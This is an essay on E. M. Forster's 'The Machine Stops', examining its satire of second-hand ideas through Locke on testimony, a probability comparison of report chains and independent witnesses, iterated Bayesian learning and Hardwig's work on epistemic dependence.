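# "Beware of first-hand ideas": E. M. Forster on second-hand knowledge and reliance on others

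## A civilisation that lives on lectures and ideas

"The Machine Stops" is a science fiction story by the English novelist E. M. Forster (1879–1970). It describes a future in which nearly all of humanity lives underground, one person to a room, and depends for everything on a worldwide system called the Machine. In the last of its three parts, a celebrated lecturer warns listeners against "first-hand ideas", which come from a person's own perception, and recommends ideas that have passed through many other minds. Forster wrote the advice as satire, but it touches a real difficulty. Most of what anyone knows about history, science or distant places is mediated knowledge, which comes through other people, records or devices. The story raises the question of how much a person can safely rely on others for knowledge, and what is lost when nobody observes things directly.

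The *Oxford and Cambridge Review* first printed the story in November 1909. Forster (1928), in *The eternal moment, and other stories*, placed it first in a volume of tales he had written before 1914, and SF Encyclopedia's entry *Forster, E M* lists a further collection in 1947. In his introduction to the collected stories, Forster called the story a reaction to "one of the earlier heavens of H. G. Wells". Mitrulescu (2026), in *Against the Machine*, takes this heaven to be *A Modern Utopia* (1905), in which Wells imagined a rationally organised World State. Flaherty (2020), in *‘The Machine Stops’*, finds that the story replies to that book at almost every level, with stasis and credulity in place of the regular travel and growing intelligence that Wells promised. Seegert (2010), in *Technology and the Fleshly Interface in Forster’s “The Machine Stops”*, adds a second target, aestheticism,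 the late nineteenth-century movement whose followers wanted to experience the world through art. The second target probably explains more about the lectures, because a World State could feed and house people by machine without teaching them to despise a view of mountains.

Critics thought little of the story for decades. In 1962 one critic found it the most tedious of Forster's tales, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books*. March-Russel writes in *When the Machine Stops* that its standing has risen since the early 1990s, and Mitrulescu notes a surge of scholarship since the 2020 lockdowns.

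In the story, Vashti, who lectures on music, lives in a hexagonal cell beneath an island in the southern hemisphere. Her son Kuno, on the other side of the earth, calls her through the Machine and asks her to visit him in person. She puts him off, then makes the journey by air-ship and hates it. Kuno tells her that he climbed to the surface without a permit, that the Machine's repair apparatus dragged him back, and that the authorities now threaten him with Homelessness, which means exposure to the outer air. Everyone supposes this is fatal. Vashti thinks him mad and goes home. Over the following years the authorities abolish the respirators that visitors to the surface need, and people begin to worship the Machine openly. When it starts to fail, nobody can repair it because nobody understands the whole of it. At the end, Kuno insists that others still live on the surface, but he, Vashti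 and the rest of the people underground die when the Machine stops.

### How ideas circulate

Vashti spends most of her waking life talking or listening. She knows several thousand people. When Kuno calls, she turns a switch that shuts out everybody else and offers him five minutes. He breaks off early, and when she turns the switch back, three minutes' worth of waiting calls come in at once. The callers ask what she thinks of the new food, when she can visit the public nurseries, whether she has had any ideas lately, and whether they may tell her theirs.

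Then she gives a ten-minute lecture on music during the Australian period. She speaks from her armchair, and her listeners see and hear her "fairly well" from theirs. She opens with a humorous account of music before the Mongols, goes on to the outburst of song that followed the Chinese conquest, and commends the remote methods of I-San-So and the Brisbane school because they had freshness and, "above all, ideas". Afterwards she and many of her audience listen to somebody else's lecture, so the lecturers and listeners are largely the same people.

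Nobody in the story defines an idea, but the conversations show that people value originality in one. Kuno tells his mother that a group of stars looks to him like a man. She replies that it is not a very good idea but is "certainly original", and asks when it first came to him. She isn't interested in whether the stars do look like a man. People ask for ideas when they greet each other, offer their own in return, and count them at the end of the day. Lying in bed, Vashti reviews the time since she last slept and finds "scarcely any" ideas. When Kuno wakes in his room after his capture, his friends are asking through the speaking-tubes whether he has come across any new ones. According to an essay in UnHerd, demand for ideas in Vashti's circle far exceeds supply.

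Vashti's journey across the world by air-ship gives her three good chances to relieve such a shortage by looking at something new, but she dismisses each view. Over the Himalayas, she asks what the white stuff in the cracks is. The attendant has forgotten the word for snow, and Vashti tells her to cover the window because the mountains give her no ideas. Over the Caucasus, cloud hides most of the view, but one of the black rocks resembles a man lying down. Vashti murmurs, "No ideas here," and draws the blind. That evening, over Greece, she looks out at a golden sea with small islands and a peninsula, repeats the remark, and draws the blind again.

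Jonsson (2012), in *Man is the Measure*, counts the blind on Greece among the places where Forster layers his meaning, and the irony is plain to any reader who knows how much European philosophy began there. The Caucasus carries a similar irony, since Greek myth places the chained Prometheus in those mountains. The Caucasus scene also shows something about what Vashti counts as an idea. Noticing that a rock looks like a man is the same sort of observation as noticing that a group of stars does, and she had accepted the stars, however grudgingly, as an idea. The chief difference is that Kuno told her about the stars, whereas nobody has told her about the rock.

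### Orion in one retelling

The stars are Orion, and Kuno's idea about them reaches Vashti's friends through her. Kuno describes four big stars that form an oblong, three close together in the middle of it, and three more hanging from those. He sees the four as a man's shoulders and knees, the middle three as a belt like the ones men used to wear, and the hanging three as a sword. Vashti does not understand, so he explains that men once carried swords to kill animals and one another. When her friends ask for ideas minutes later, she tells them that four stars and three in the middle "were like a man", and she doubts there is much in it.

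Vashti reduces Kuno's ten stars to seven. She omits the sword and does not say that the middle three stars form a belt. She also leaves out the shoulders and knees, which helped a listener fit the figure to the stars. Anyone under a clear sky could use Kuno's description to find the constellation and decide whether it looks like a man, but Vashti's would hardly help because it fits a great many groups of seven stars. She does not mention that Kuno saw the stars from an air-ship and longs to see them again from the ground. She adds her low opinion of the idea, and a friend who wanted to repeat the idea would have little else to pass on.

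Vashti does not mean to deceive anyone, and she heard the original only moments before. She keeps the part that sounds like an idea and drops the details, which are of no use to someone who intends to exchange the idea and never to look up at the sky.

The example is awkward for Kuno too. Jonsson points out that Kuno is reinventing Orion, one of the oldest figures people have seen in the sky, and neither he nor his mother knows it. Despite all its lectures, their culture has not passed the constellation on to either of them. Kuno also could not have seen a belt and a sword in the stars unless somebody had taught him that men once wore them, so his first-hand idea depended on second-hand knowledge.

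### The bloom on the grape

Some of what Kuno feels never reaches Vashti. When he mentions the air-ship, he stops in mid-sentence, and she thinks he looks sad. She cannot be sure, because she sees him on a round plate that glows blue in her hands, and the Machine does not transmit "nuances of expression". It gives only a general idea of people, which Vashti considers good enough for all practical purposes.

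Forster's narrator compares the missing part to the bloom on a grape, the fine powdery coating that rubs off at a touch. A since-discredited philosophy held this "imponderable bloom" to be the essence of human contact. The Machine ignores it, as the makers of artificial fruit ignore the bloom on a grape. "Imponderable" literally means "unable to be weighed", which partly explains why a system built to supply measurable wants would leave the bloom out.

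Readers disagree about what the bloom is. Mitrulescu cites the critic Francesca Pierini, who takes it to be a quality of bodily presence that no screen can reproduce. For Jonsson, knowing whether your son is sad is itself a practical purpose, and Vashti's wondering about it shows that the general idea does not satisfy her. On this reading, a sharper picture would restore at least some of what is lost. The story allows both readings, but Kuno's complaint that he sees "something like you in this plate" favours Pierini's, since he would presumably say the same of a better plate.

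Everybody else puts up with it partly because the Machine supplies one standard article to the whole world. Vashti dislikes her bed, which is too large for her, but all beds are the same size and adding a second size would mean vast alterations. She also has little time for nuances, since she has several thousand acquaintances and can spare only five minutes for her son. And she has almost nothing to compare the image with, as the passenger she meets in the lift on her way to the air-ship is the first person she has seen face to face for months. Berger (2020), in *The Horror of Direct Experience*, extends the point to all the senses, arguing that everything Vashti perceives in her room is a serviceable copy, down to the imitation marble of the bath.

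A standard like this can fall, and people soon stop noticing. In Part Three, the Machine's music develops a gasping sigh at the climax of a Brisbane symphony. Vashti, who has lectured on the Brisbane school, complains angrily, but nothing happens, and in time she accepts the sigh "as part of the melody". People get used to mouldy artificial fruit in the same way.

### The terrors of direct experience

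Vashti's first attempt to leave her room lasts a few seconds. She presses a button, the wall opens, and she sees the tunnel that leads to the air-ship station. It curves, though not quite as she remembered, and it is a little less bright than a lecturer had suggested. For once she can check a lecture against the thing it described, and the lecture is slightly wrong. Forster writes that "the terrors of direct experience" seize her. She retreats, the wall closes, and she tells Kuno that she is unwell.

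Vashti finds the air-ship worse. It differs from the one she has seen in the cinematophote, the Machine's device for moving pictures, and above all it smells. When a blind flies up and sunlight enters her cabin, she rings for help in horror. Later she swerves away from a sunbeam, and the attendant steadies her with a hand. "How dare you!" says Vashti, and the attendant apologises for keeping her from falling.

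Vashti is often upset by details that the copy left out, such as the smell or the exact curve of the tunnel. Her reaction is more than squeamishness, because she has had no practice in dealing with such things. The fear is not part of human nature either. The air-ships have many skylights because their builders lived when people still wanted to look directly at the world. Jonsson argues that the inhabitants have changed more by culture than by biology, since Kuno remains curious and can retrain his muscles fairly quickly.

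### Two lectures on the sea

Some people in Part One still go and see things for themselves. The lecture that Vashti hears after her own is about the sea, and its speaker "had donned a respirator and visited it lately". Mitrulescu writes that people underground lecture on subjects they have never experienced. That is true of Vashti, who lectures on Australian music, but not of this speaker, and others could make similar trips, since at this stage anyone may summon a respirator and apply for an Egression-permit. Seegert describes such trips as expeditions for raw material that people then turn into lectures, which seems right, since the speaker went to the sea to get ideas. Still, a listener who doubted the account could question the speaker or visit the sea.

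Vashti mentions this lecture once more, in Kuno's room. When he tells her that he has been outside, she cites it to show that visiting the surface is perfectly legal. She has taken only a point about permits from an eyewitness account of the sea.

Some years later, in Part Three, the authorities abolish respirators, and with them the motor vehicles that visitors used on the surface. Although this follows Kuno's escape, Forster does not give the escape as the cause. He presents the abolition as the expression of an existing tendency, which the Central Committee merely announced. Advanced thinkers like Vashti had always considered such outings vulgar and "unproductive of ideas". Anyone still curious about the earth can listen to a gramophone or look into a cinematophote. Only a few lecturers object, complaining that they have lost access to their subject-matter, and they soon give way when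 they find that a lecture on the sea is "none the less stimulating when compiled out of other lectures".

They may well be right about the stimulation. For a while the lectures might not be bad, since a compiler who drew on a dozen people who had visited the sea could give a fuller account than any one of them. But nobody can now make new observations. If two old lectures disagree, no one can go back and settle the matter, and if a coastline changes, no one will find out. The next compiler will work partly from earlier compilations. Orion lost its sword in a single retelling, though Kuno was still there to describe it again. These lecturers test a lecture only by whether it stimulates the audience, which people who have never seen the sea can still report.

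So far the lecturers have only accepted second-hand knowledge without protest. Now one of the most advanced of them teaches it as a doctrine, in a speech that opens "Beware of first-hand ideas!"

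## The lecturer's case for tenth-hand ideas

Forster's unnamed lecturer tells his audience not to learn anything about his subject, the French Revolution, but to learn what he thinks a series of earlier thinkers thought about it. He argues that so-called first-hand ideas are only physical impressions "produced by love and fear", on which nobody could build a philosophy. An idea that has passed through other minds is further from direct observation, and so further from love and fear. These minds should be "many and varied" so that one authority offsets the faults of another. He concludes that his listeners can judge the Revolution better than he can, and that their descendants will judge it better still, since each generation adds another intermediary.

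The first step creates a problem for the rest of the argument. If an eyewitness's impressions contain only love and fear, removing these leaves later minds nothing to work on. The lecturer has a much better case if the impressions also contain some information about what happened, but then first-hand ideas do exist, and the task is to separate the information from the feeling.

### The case at its best

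People who live through a revolution usually want one side to win and fear the other, and they see only the streets they are in. Mirabeau, the one eyewitness the lecturer cites, was a leading orator of the National Assembly in 1789. From 1790 he also took money from Louis XVI for secret advice. When he died in April 1791, Paris gave him a hero's burial in the Panthéon. In late 1792 the revolutionaries found evidence of the payments among the king's papers, and eventually removed his body. Someone who reads a biography of Mirabeau today is in some ways better placed to judge him than a Parisian who had heard him speak.

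Historians also correct one another, much as the lecturer says. A royalist's account of 1789 provokes a republican's, and a third writer who has read both can allow for the sympathies of each. Some institutions prefer second-hand knowledge as a matter of policy. *Lafcadio Hearn In The Days Of The Machine* (Holbo, 2017), a blog post, quotes the speech, and a commenter there, Andrew Brown, calls it the justification of Wikipedia's rule against original research. Brown adds that the rule leads to the same uniform, anachronistic surface that Forster describes. The rule still makes sense, because readers of an encyclopaedia cannot easily check what an anonymous editor claims to have seen.

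### From Mirabeau to the audience

The lecturer lists his authorities from the latest to the earliest, ending with Mirabeau. Mirabeau died before the monarchy fell and before the Terror, so the lecturer has no eyewitness for most of what people now associate with the Revolution. Thomas Carlyle, the next earliest, was born in 1795 and published his history of the Revolution in 1837. Carlyle drew on many memoirs and earlier histories, but the lecturer cites him only for what he thought Mirabeau said. Lafcadio Hearn (1850–1904), a writer who settled in Japan, lectured on English literature in Tokyo, which makes him a plausible reader of Carlyle.

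After Hearn, the authorities seem to be inventions. Chi-Bo-Sing and Ho-Yung fit a future in which there has been a Chinese conquest, which Vashti mentions in her own lecture. Gutch comes next, and the last two names, Urizen and Enicharmon, come from the private mythology of William Blake, who lived through the Revolution and wrote a poem about it. Blake's Urizen represents reason as a maker of laws and measurements. "Enicharmon" is an altered form of Enitharmon, the partner of Los, who represents imagination. The two may be future scholars with Blakean names, or they may be Blake's own characters, whom a culture that never looks at original sources has mistaken for historians.

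That makes eight names, and the lecturer refers to "these eight great minds" in the 1928 edition and in XXIIVV's *tenth hand*. Other online copies, including Holbo's and the one in HiLobrow's *The Machine Stops (8)*, have "ten great minds", which doesn't match the list. Eight names also fit the lecturer's recommendation of tenth-hand ideas. If Mirabeau's idea is first-hand, Carlyle's is second-hand, the lecturer's is ninth-hand, and the one his listeners receive is tenth-hand. "Ten" may come from another printing, or from somebody who wanted the number to match "tenth-hand".

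The copies with "ten" that Holbo and HiLobrow reproduce also have "life and fear" where the 1928 edition has "love and fear". This change does more harm because it all but removes the lecturer's complaint. Love and fear make a witness take sides, so the 1928 wording makes a fair complaint about bias.

Holbo had a nagging memory that some philosopher had pontificated about the thought of Lafcadio Hearn. It took him months to realise that the philosopher was Forster's lecturer. He had remembered the idea but forgotten its source, and so had forgotten that it was a joke.

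### A chain of reports and a group of witnesses

The lecturer's argument goes wrong where he expects the authorities to counteract one another. He says that Urizen must counteract the scepticism of Ho-Yung and Enicharmon, and that he himself must counteract the impetuosity of Gutch. But the audience is to learn what Enicharmon thought Urizen thought. Urizen cannot correct Enicharmon, who writes later, and his views reach the audience only as the sceptical Enicharmon understood them. The lecturer's advice would make sense if the audience could compare all the books directly. He has the same problem with Gutch, whose views reach him through Urizen and then Enicharmon. If they have already toned Gutch down, the lecturer will overcorrect, and he cannot know this without reading Gutch.

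The lecturer has confused a chain of transmission, in which each person knows only what the previous one said, with a group of independent witnesses, who each observed the event and did not copy one another. The philosopher John Locke distinguished the two in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in the late seventeenth century. He starts from a rule of English law that an attested copy of a record is good proof, but a copy of a copy is not admissible, however credible the people who vouch for it. Locke thinks the same caution applies to testimony in general. A credible person who knows of a thing directly gives good proof of it, a second person who repeats the report gives weaker proof, and a third who repeats the second gives weaker proof still. He complains of people who follow "an inverted rule of probability" and trust an opinion more because it has grown old, which is what the lecturer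 does and recommends to others.

Locke also explains why distance from the source does not remove bias. "Passion, interest, inadvertency" and a thousand odder causes may lead one writer to misreport another. Carlyle and Gutch have loves and fears of their own, so each intermediary may dilute Mirabeau's bias but add another.

Locke still says he thinks nothing more valuable than the records of antiquity, and he wishes there were more of them. He can no more doubt that Julius Caesar lived and beat Pompey in battle than he can doubt what his own acquaintances do, because credible historians report it and no writer contradicts it. His warning applies to a claim that rests on one original witness. The claim becomes no more credible when a hundred later writers cite that witness, one after another.

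Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a crowd broke the windows at Versailles, passes along a chain of people. The first person sees the event and reports it correctly 90% of the time. Each later person repeats the answer they heard 90% of the time and otherwise reverses it, and the errors are independent. After two people the answer is right 82% of the time, because either both were right (81%) or the second reversed the first one's mistake (1%). A chain of *n* people gives the right answer with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2. For ten people this is about 55%, hardly better than a coin toss.

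Suppose instead that all these people see the event for themselves, each is right 90% of the time, and the listener goes with the majority. The majority of three such witnesses is right 97.2% of the time. The table compares the two arrangements for up to nine people, the number who stand between the Revolution and the lecturer's audience.

| Number of people | Right answer from a chain | Right answer from a majority of independent witnesses |
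|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 75.6% | 97.2% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 99.1% |
| 9 | 56.7% | 99.9% |

Some mistakes in the chain do counteract each other, as the lecturer claims. The chance that none of the ten people makes a mistake is only about 35%, and the other 20 percentage points of the chance of a correct final answer come from mistakes that happen to cancel. But nobody in the chain knows whether they are cancelling a mistake or making one. The cancelling also depends on having only two possible answers. If the question is what Mirabeau said, a second misreport will rarely restore his words.

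The result depends heavily on the 90%, which is an assumption. Careful copyists who are right 99% of the time would still deliver the right answer about 91% of the time after ten copies, which is one reason people can trust old texts that survive only in late manuscripts. But each of the lecturer's authorities reports what he thinks the last one thought, rather than copying him word for word. The figures for witnesses are also too optimistic if they share a prejudice, since three royalists in the same crowd may all make the same mistake.

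The discovery of Mirabeau's payments fits the second arrangement. Later generations could judge him more accurately than his contemporaries because somebody found the king's papers, which were evidence from the time that did not depend on Mirabeau's public statements. Historians correct one another largely by going back to such evidence. The lecturer tells his audience to give up this practice, though he wants its benefit.

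### The Revolution in the days of the Machine

The lecturer's voice rises at the end as he foresees a generation that has got "beyond facts, beyond impressions", a colourless generation "seraphically free / From taint of personality". The verse comes from George Meredith's "The Lark Ascending" (1881), with "from" in place of Meredith's "of". Meredith was praising the song of a skylark, which a listener has to go outdoors to hear. The copy that Holbo quotes runs the words into the prose without quotation marks, which hides the borrowing.

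The lecturer predicts that this generation will see the Revolution as it "would have happened, had it taken place in the days of the Machine", rather than as it happened or as they would like it to have happened. Under certain assumptions, something very like this prediction comes true, even though it sounds like nonsense.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied how languages change when each generation learns from the one before. They do not make the comparison with the lecture, but their model has the same structure as the lecturer's chain. The first learner sees some data, such as a set of utterances, and forms a hypothesis about the language behind them. That learner then produces new utterances from the hypothesis, the second learner sees only these, and so on.

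Each learner starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives to different hypotheses before seeing any data. It then uses Bayes' rule to update those probabilities on the data, and the result is its posterior. Griffiths and Kalish assume that all the learners have the same prior, that each learns only from the previous one, and that each picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior probability. After many generations, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis equals the hypothesis's prior probability, regardless of what the first learner saw.

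To see why, suppose that in some generation each hypothesis occurs as often as the prior predicts. Each possible set of data *d* then occurs with its overall probability p(*d*), and the next learner adopts hypothesis *h* with probability p(*h* | *d*). Summing over all possible data gives Σ p(*h* | *d*) p(*d*) = p(*h*), which is the prior again. So once the distribution of hypotheses matches the prior, it stays the same. By a standard theorem, the chain will approach this distribution from any starting point, provided that learners can eventually move from any hypothesis to any other and do not cycle through them with a fixed period.

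The chain of ten people above follows the same mathematics. Those people leaned towards neither answer, so their reports drifted towards 50%. Suppose instead that people underground expect crowds to be orderly. Someone who hears that a crowd was violent reports an orderly one 20% of the time, while someone who hears that it was orderly reports violence only 5% of the time. Griffiths and Kalish's formula for two alternatives gives "orderly" a long-run share of 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 80%. After ten retellings, the audience hears that the crowd was orderly about 75% of the time if it was violent and about 81% if it was orderly, so they learn very little about the crowd.

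The lecturer's distinction between what the future generation would like and what it will see also holds, because a prior consists of what people expect, which may not be what they want.

The result depends on the theorem's assumptions. Griffiths and Kalish find that when learners always choose the single most probable hypothesis, the outcome depends on how much information each learner passes on as well as on the prior. Real people may not behave like either sort of learner, though Kalish (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, reports an experiment in which people learned mathematical relationships from one another in sequence, and the results did settle on the learners' own biases. The theorem also requires identical intermediaries, whereas the lecturer asks for varied ones. Mirabeau, Carlyle and Hearn were varied, but every new intermediary will come from the Machine's own population, and Forster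 describes people there as "almost exactly alike all over the world". The requirement that each learns only from the last is the easiest to break, since a single historian could do it by going back to Mirabeau's speeches, but the lecturer has told everyone not to do that.

The story hints at what a revolution in the days of the Machine would look like. There has been a Great Rebellion, after which the authorities put the rebels out into the open air and left their bones near the exits as a lesson. Later, when a mechanical fault stops the beds from appearing, people decide at once that somebody is trying to become king and "reintroduce the personal element", and they call for his death.

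### Scholars, and the lecturer's later career

The speech receives tremendous applause. The narrator remarks that it only voiced people's existing feeling that they should ignore facts about the earth. Some people now propose abolishing the air-ships as well. The reverent tone of the ending also encourages those who have been worshipping the Machine in private to talk about their worship.

Seegert reads the string of authorities as a "satiric jab" at the academy, and suggests that it anticipates later literary theories in which words refer only to other words. The satire is surely there, since footnotes to footnotes were a familiar fault of scholarship long before 1909. Forster returned to the subject in *Aspects of the Novel* (1927), which began as lectures at Trinity College, Cambridge. There he describes the "pseudo-scholar", who classifies books by period or tendency and talks around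 them without having read them properly. Forster counts himself among the pseudo-scholars, and says that the only way to find out what is in a book is to read it.

This is a milder demand than a ban on second-hand knowledge. Someone who reads Carlyle learns about the Revolution at second hand but knows Carlyle's account at first hand, and so can at least say accurately what he wrote, which the lecturer's audience cannot do.

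Forster can hardly have objected to lectures, since he gave them himself and later talked about books on BBC radio. According to *E.M. Forster, Middle Manager*, an essay on the broadcasts, he called these talks "recommendations" and refused to call them criticism or even reviewing. He read out the titles of the books at the end of each broadcast, so listeners who distrusted his opinion knew what to read to check it.

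When the beds fail, the committee in charge of repairs admits that the repairing machinery needs repair too. Forster then brings back the lecturer, "he of the French Revolution, who gilded each new decay with splendour". He says that of course everyone will stop complaining, do without beds, and wait patiently, because he feels sure that the Machine would wish it. His audience applauds again. Only the old and the sick are ungrateful, because it is rumoured that Euthanasia is also out of order and that pain has come back.

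Then the air turns foul and the light dims, until Vashti can sometimes scarcely see across her room. "Courage, courage!" cries the lecturer, asking what it matters so long as the Machine goes on, since to it "the darkness and the light are one". He has adapted Psalm 139, in which darkness and light are alike to God. The claim may well be true of the Machine, which does not need to see or breathe as people do.

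## Kuno's case for seeing for himself

Kuno argues for direct experience some years before the lecturer argues against it. When Vashti visits his room, he makes his case mostly by telling her what he did, with little theory. He walked until he had a sense of distance again, worked out where an old way to the surface might survive, and climbed it.

### Near and far

People underground say that the Machine has annihilated space. Kuno thinks it has annihilated only their sense of space, and he tries to recover it by walking up and down the railway platform outside his room until he is tired. From then on he calls a place near only if he can reach it quickly on foot, so the vomitory, as people call an exit to the surface, is far, although a train would get him there in thirty-eight seconds. "Man is the measure," he concludes. Seegert notes that this is a saying of the Greek philosopher Protagoras,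 which Kuno takes literally, using feet to measure distance and hands to measure ownership.

Travel time by train is a good measure of distance only while the trains run. When the Machine fails, people crowd the platforms and try to summon trains that never come, and the vomitory is then far even for those who judge distance by train.

Kuno then paces the platform on every storey, up to the topmost. The platforms are all alike, so he gains only stronger muscles and a better sense of space. He then reasons that the builders of the city still breathed the outer air, so they must have had ventilation shafts. Any traces of these must be in the railway tunnels of the top storey, since he can account for the space everywhere else. He searches the tunnels and, after many visits, finds a black gap in the tiles. He needed strong arms to climb the shaft, but he found it by reasoning about the past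 and then checking, so Berger's label for him, "pure physicality" (in contrast to Vashti's "pure mentality"), does not fit this episode.

According to the Book of the Machine, the instruction manual in every room, nobody can get out except through the vomitories. Kuno tells his mother that "the Book's wrong, for I have been out on my feet". He could refute this kind of claim with a single trip, but he would never have found the mistake through lectures compiled from the Book.

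### The hills of Wessex

Before the climb, Kuno exercises until he can hang by his hands and hold his pillow at arm's length for many minutes. He summons a respirator, climbs a ladder in the dark, and hits his head on the metal stopper that seals the shaft. He jumps for a handle he thinks may be at its centre, and catches it. The handle turns under his weight, and the air from below blows the stopper out of the earth with Kuno clinging to it.

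Kuno lands in a grassy hollow, bleeding from the nose and ears. His respirator bobs out of reach on the fountain of escaping air, and he stays alive by breathing at the fountain's edge until the hollow holds enough air for him to stand. Towards sunset he reaches the top of the bank and sees some low, colourless hills and a belt of pearl-coloured mist. That night the long white worms of the Mending Apparatus, the Machine's repair system, drag him back down.

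Kuno thinks he has gained things the Machine could not give him. He has a way to measure space, and he has brought back facts about the surface. Vashti had told him that the surface was "only dust and mud" and that the outer air kills at once. He found grass and ferns, and he survived for hours, though partly on the Machine's air.

He also wants contact with people, which is why he made his mother cross the world to hear the story. The visit gives him less of it than he hoped. Vashti averts her eyes, is too well-bred to shake his hand, and looks at him only when he mentions Homelessness. When he describes the jump, she feels disgust even with tears in her eyes, and she goes home unpersuaded. They meet once more as the Machine fails, when it is so dark that she has to find him by his voice. "We touch, we talk, not through the Machine," he says. She asks only now, as if she might believe the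 answer, whether there are still people on the surface.

### What Kuno owes to lectures

Kuno knew that the hollow was in Wessex because he had gone to a lecture on the kingdom's rise and borders before he set out. Another lecture had taught him that darkness comes early there when the sun is in Scorpio, so he hurried. He calls this the "first bit of useful information I have ever got from a lecture" and expects it to be the last. The joke is unfair to the lecturers, since one of them had also told him where he was. Somebody must also have taught him that people once breathed the outer air, or he would never have looked for a shaft.

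The lectures also shaped what Kuno saw. He says that the turf was a skin with muscles rippling under it, and that he saw the hills as Ælfrid (Alfred the Great) saw them when he defeated the Danes. Looking at the hills could not have taught him how Alfred saw them. Seegert remarks that Kuno's supposedly raw experience "comes pre-cooked", with English history already in it. Still, the lecturer on Wessex had dealt only with its rise as a kingdom, and probably did not mention the mist Kuno saw that evening.

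Kuno's plan for saving people relies on others even more heavily. He admits that he has only one remedy, which is "to tell men again and again" that he has seen the hills. This is testimony, so everyone who believes him will have a second-hand idea of Wessex. If they all trusted only their own eyes, telling them would achieve nothing. He needs some people to go and look and the rest to listen to them.

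### "Because I have seen them"

Vashti does not listen for long. She reminds Kuno of the rebels' bones around the vomitories and says that the surface no longer supports life. She asks whether any air-ship has detected higher forms of life there and whether any lecturer has dealt with them, and he answers no to both. When she asks why he is so obstinate, he explodes: "Because I have seen them." He says that a woman came to help him when he called, and that one of the worms killed her by piercing her throat. The narrator gives Vashti's verdict, "He was mad," and she leaves.

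Her questions are more reasonable than they sound, since other people had visited the surface and might well have reported anyone living there. But the lack of reports is weak evidence if nobody has searched. Kuno has just told her that no one ever looks out of air-ships, and she drew the blinds on her own journey. Visitors on the ground went only a mile or two. The bones are a biased sample, because anyone who survived would have walked away from the exits. Vashti knows that a few rebels did crawl away, but she assumes that they died too. Her question about lecturers, if she means it as a test, would rule out every discovery, since a lecturer cannot discuss something before somebody has found it.

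Vashti has also changed her mind a little without noticing. Before Kuno's climb she said that no life remained on the surface, but now she admits that "ferns and a little grass may survive". She probably got this from the story Kuno had just told her, accepting the part of his testimony that does not trouble her.

Vashti could have checked some of the rest of Kuno's story. Wessex lies directly above the room where they are talking, and respirators are still legal. The worms had stripped the hollow of everything they could move, so she might have found no trace of the woman, but even a bare hollow would have supported his story.

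The reader has only Kuno's word for the surface people, but several things count in his favour. The Committee's threat of Homelessness confirms that he got out, and he gains nothing by the story. His account also has gaps that the woman's presence would explain. He says there is a part his mother will never know, and he failed to notice his respirator falling at sunset because he was "occupied with other things". Later he is right that the Machine is stopping, an idea Vashti and her friends find absurd.

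On the other hand, Kuno had lost blood, was breathing bad air and had heard voices in the shaft, and the climb ended with a blow to the head. He describes only one woman, who died, yet in the final scene he says he has "seen them, spoken to them, loved them", meaning the surface people. The narrator never confirms any of this and says outright that the outer air kills the Homeless, though he often repeats official opinion as if he believed it. Both Seegert and Jonsson take the survivors to be real. That is the natural reading, because the ending offers no other hope for humanity, but Kuno is the only witness.

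### The body as an interface

Seegert also questions whether Kuno's experience was direct at all, since any contact with the world goes through something, and the body is itself an interface. People overlook this because they are used to their bodies, just as Vashti is used to her buttons and screen. If a foot makes more authentic contact with the ground than a tyre does, Seegert asks, must the foot be bare, or do sandals and hiking boots count? Kuno himself wore the Machine's clothes and breathed its air as he lay on the grass.

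This is a good objection to Kuno's vision, during the climb, of a naked humanity that needs no tubes or buttons, but a weaker one to his claim to knowledge. Perception through eyes, spectacles or a telescope still depends on what is there. If the surface had been dust and mud, Kuno would have seen that, whereas a lecture compiled from other lectures would have been the same either way.

Seegert thinks some interfaces are better than others. He suggests asking what a person connects with, instead of whether the connection is authentic. Kuno does well by this test because the hills he sees are neither human nor man-made, unlike everything Vashti meets in her room.

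### Ninety-nine physicists

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985), a philosophical article that does not mention Forster, poses a harder problem for Kuno. Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer, along with countless other things for which he lacks the evidence. He could imagine getting the evidence for any one of them, but life is too short to get it for all. He does have good reason to believe that somebody else has good reason to believe them. He argues that this can make a belief rational even when the believer could not do the expert's research, judge it or even understand it. Otherwise, the more a culture knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be. People who insisted on judging everything for themselves would end up with crude and untested opinions.

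His main example is a physics paper from 1983 with 99 authors. It concerns charmed particles, which decay almost as soon as they form. One of the authors, William Bugg, explained to Hardwig how the team did the work:

- Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years.
- Some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data.
- Five groups went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events, from which they isolated 47 that involved charm. One group, which analysed about a third of the data, spent about 60 person-years on it.

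No one person could have done all this, so Kuno could not have learned about charmed particles by seeing for himself. Many of the paper's authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence, or the team knows the result although no member does.

Like these physicists, the people who run the Machine each understand only part of what they work on. But Hardwig also requires a chain of authority to end with someone who has the evidence. In the experiment, somebody had done each part of the work and seen the results, and the team met to argue about the analysis. The Machine's operators have only the directions its builders left, and each has mastered only part of them. Vashti's belief about the surface has even less support. As far as the story shows, nobody has ever searched for survivors,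 so there may be no one with evidence at the end of her chain.

### When nobody can go and look

Kuno can therefore accept most of what Hardwig says, because his case does not require everyone to climb a shaft. Hardwig notes that scientists seldom repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and something about it seems suspicious. But they can do so when it matters, which is part of why it is reasonable to trust them. People underground could trust a lecture on the sea for the same reason, until the authorities abolished respirators. Being able to check is not enough by itself, though, since respirators were available when Vashti called Kuno mad and she did not use one.

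Jonsson gives this reply some support by reading the collapse as a failure to keep track of the wider environment. People treat the Machine as a complete world, although it is part of a larger one, and they have cut themselves off from any information that would help them respond to changes outside it. Jonsson compares the Book to a survival handbook with gaps in it, which is useful alongside other sources but fatal to those who rely on it alone. She blames the collapse on this isolation and criticises Forster for blaming tools as well, because humans have always needed tools. Even Robinson Crusoe, she notes, fetched some from his wrecked ship.

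Her reading explains why the collapse kills everyone better than it explains why the Machine breaks down. Forster's narrator says in passing that humanity had exploited nature too far, but the fault people hear about is within the Machine, whose Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. A walk in Wessex would not have revealed that fault, though it might have shown people that they had somewhere to go. At the end some people scream for respirators, which the authorities abolished years earlier.

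### Getting used to it

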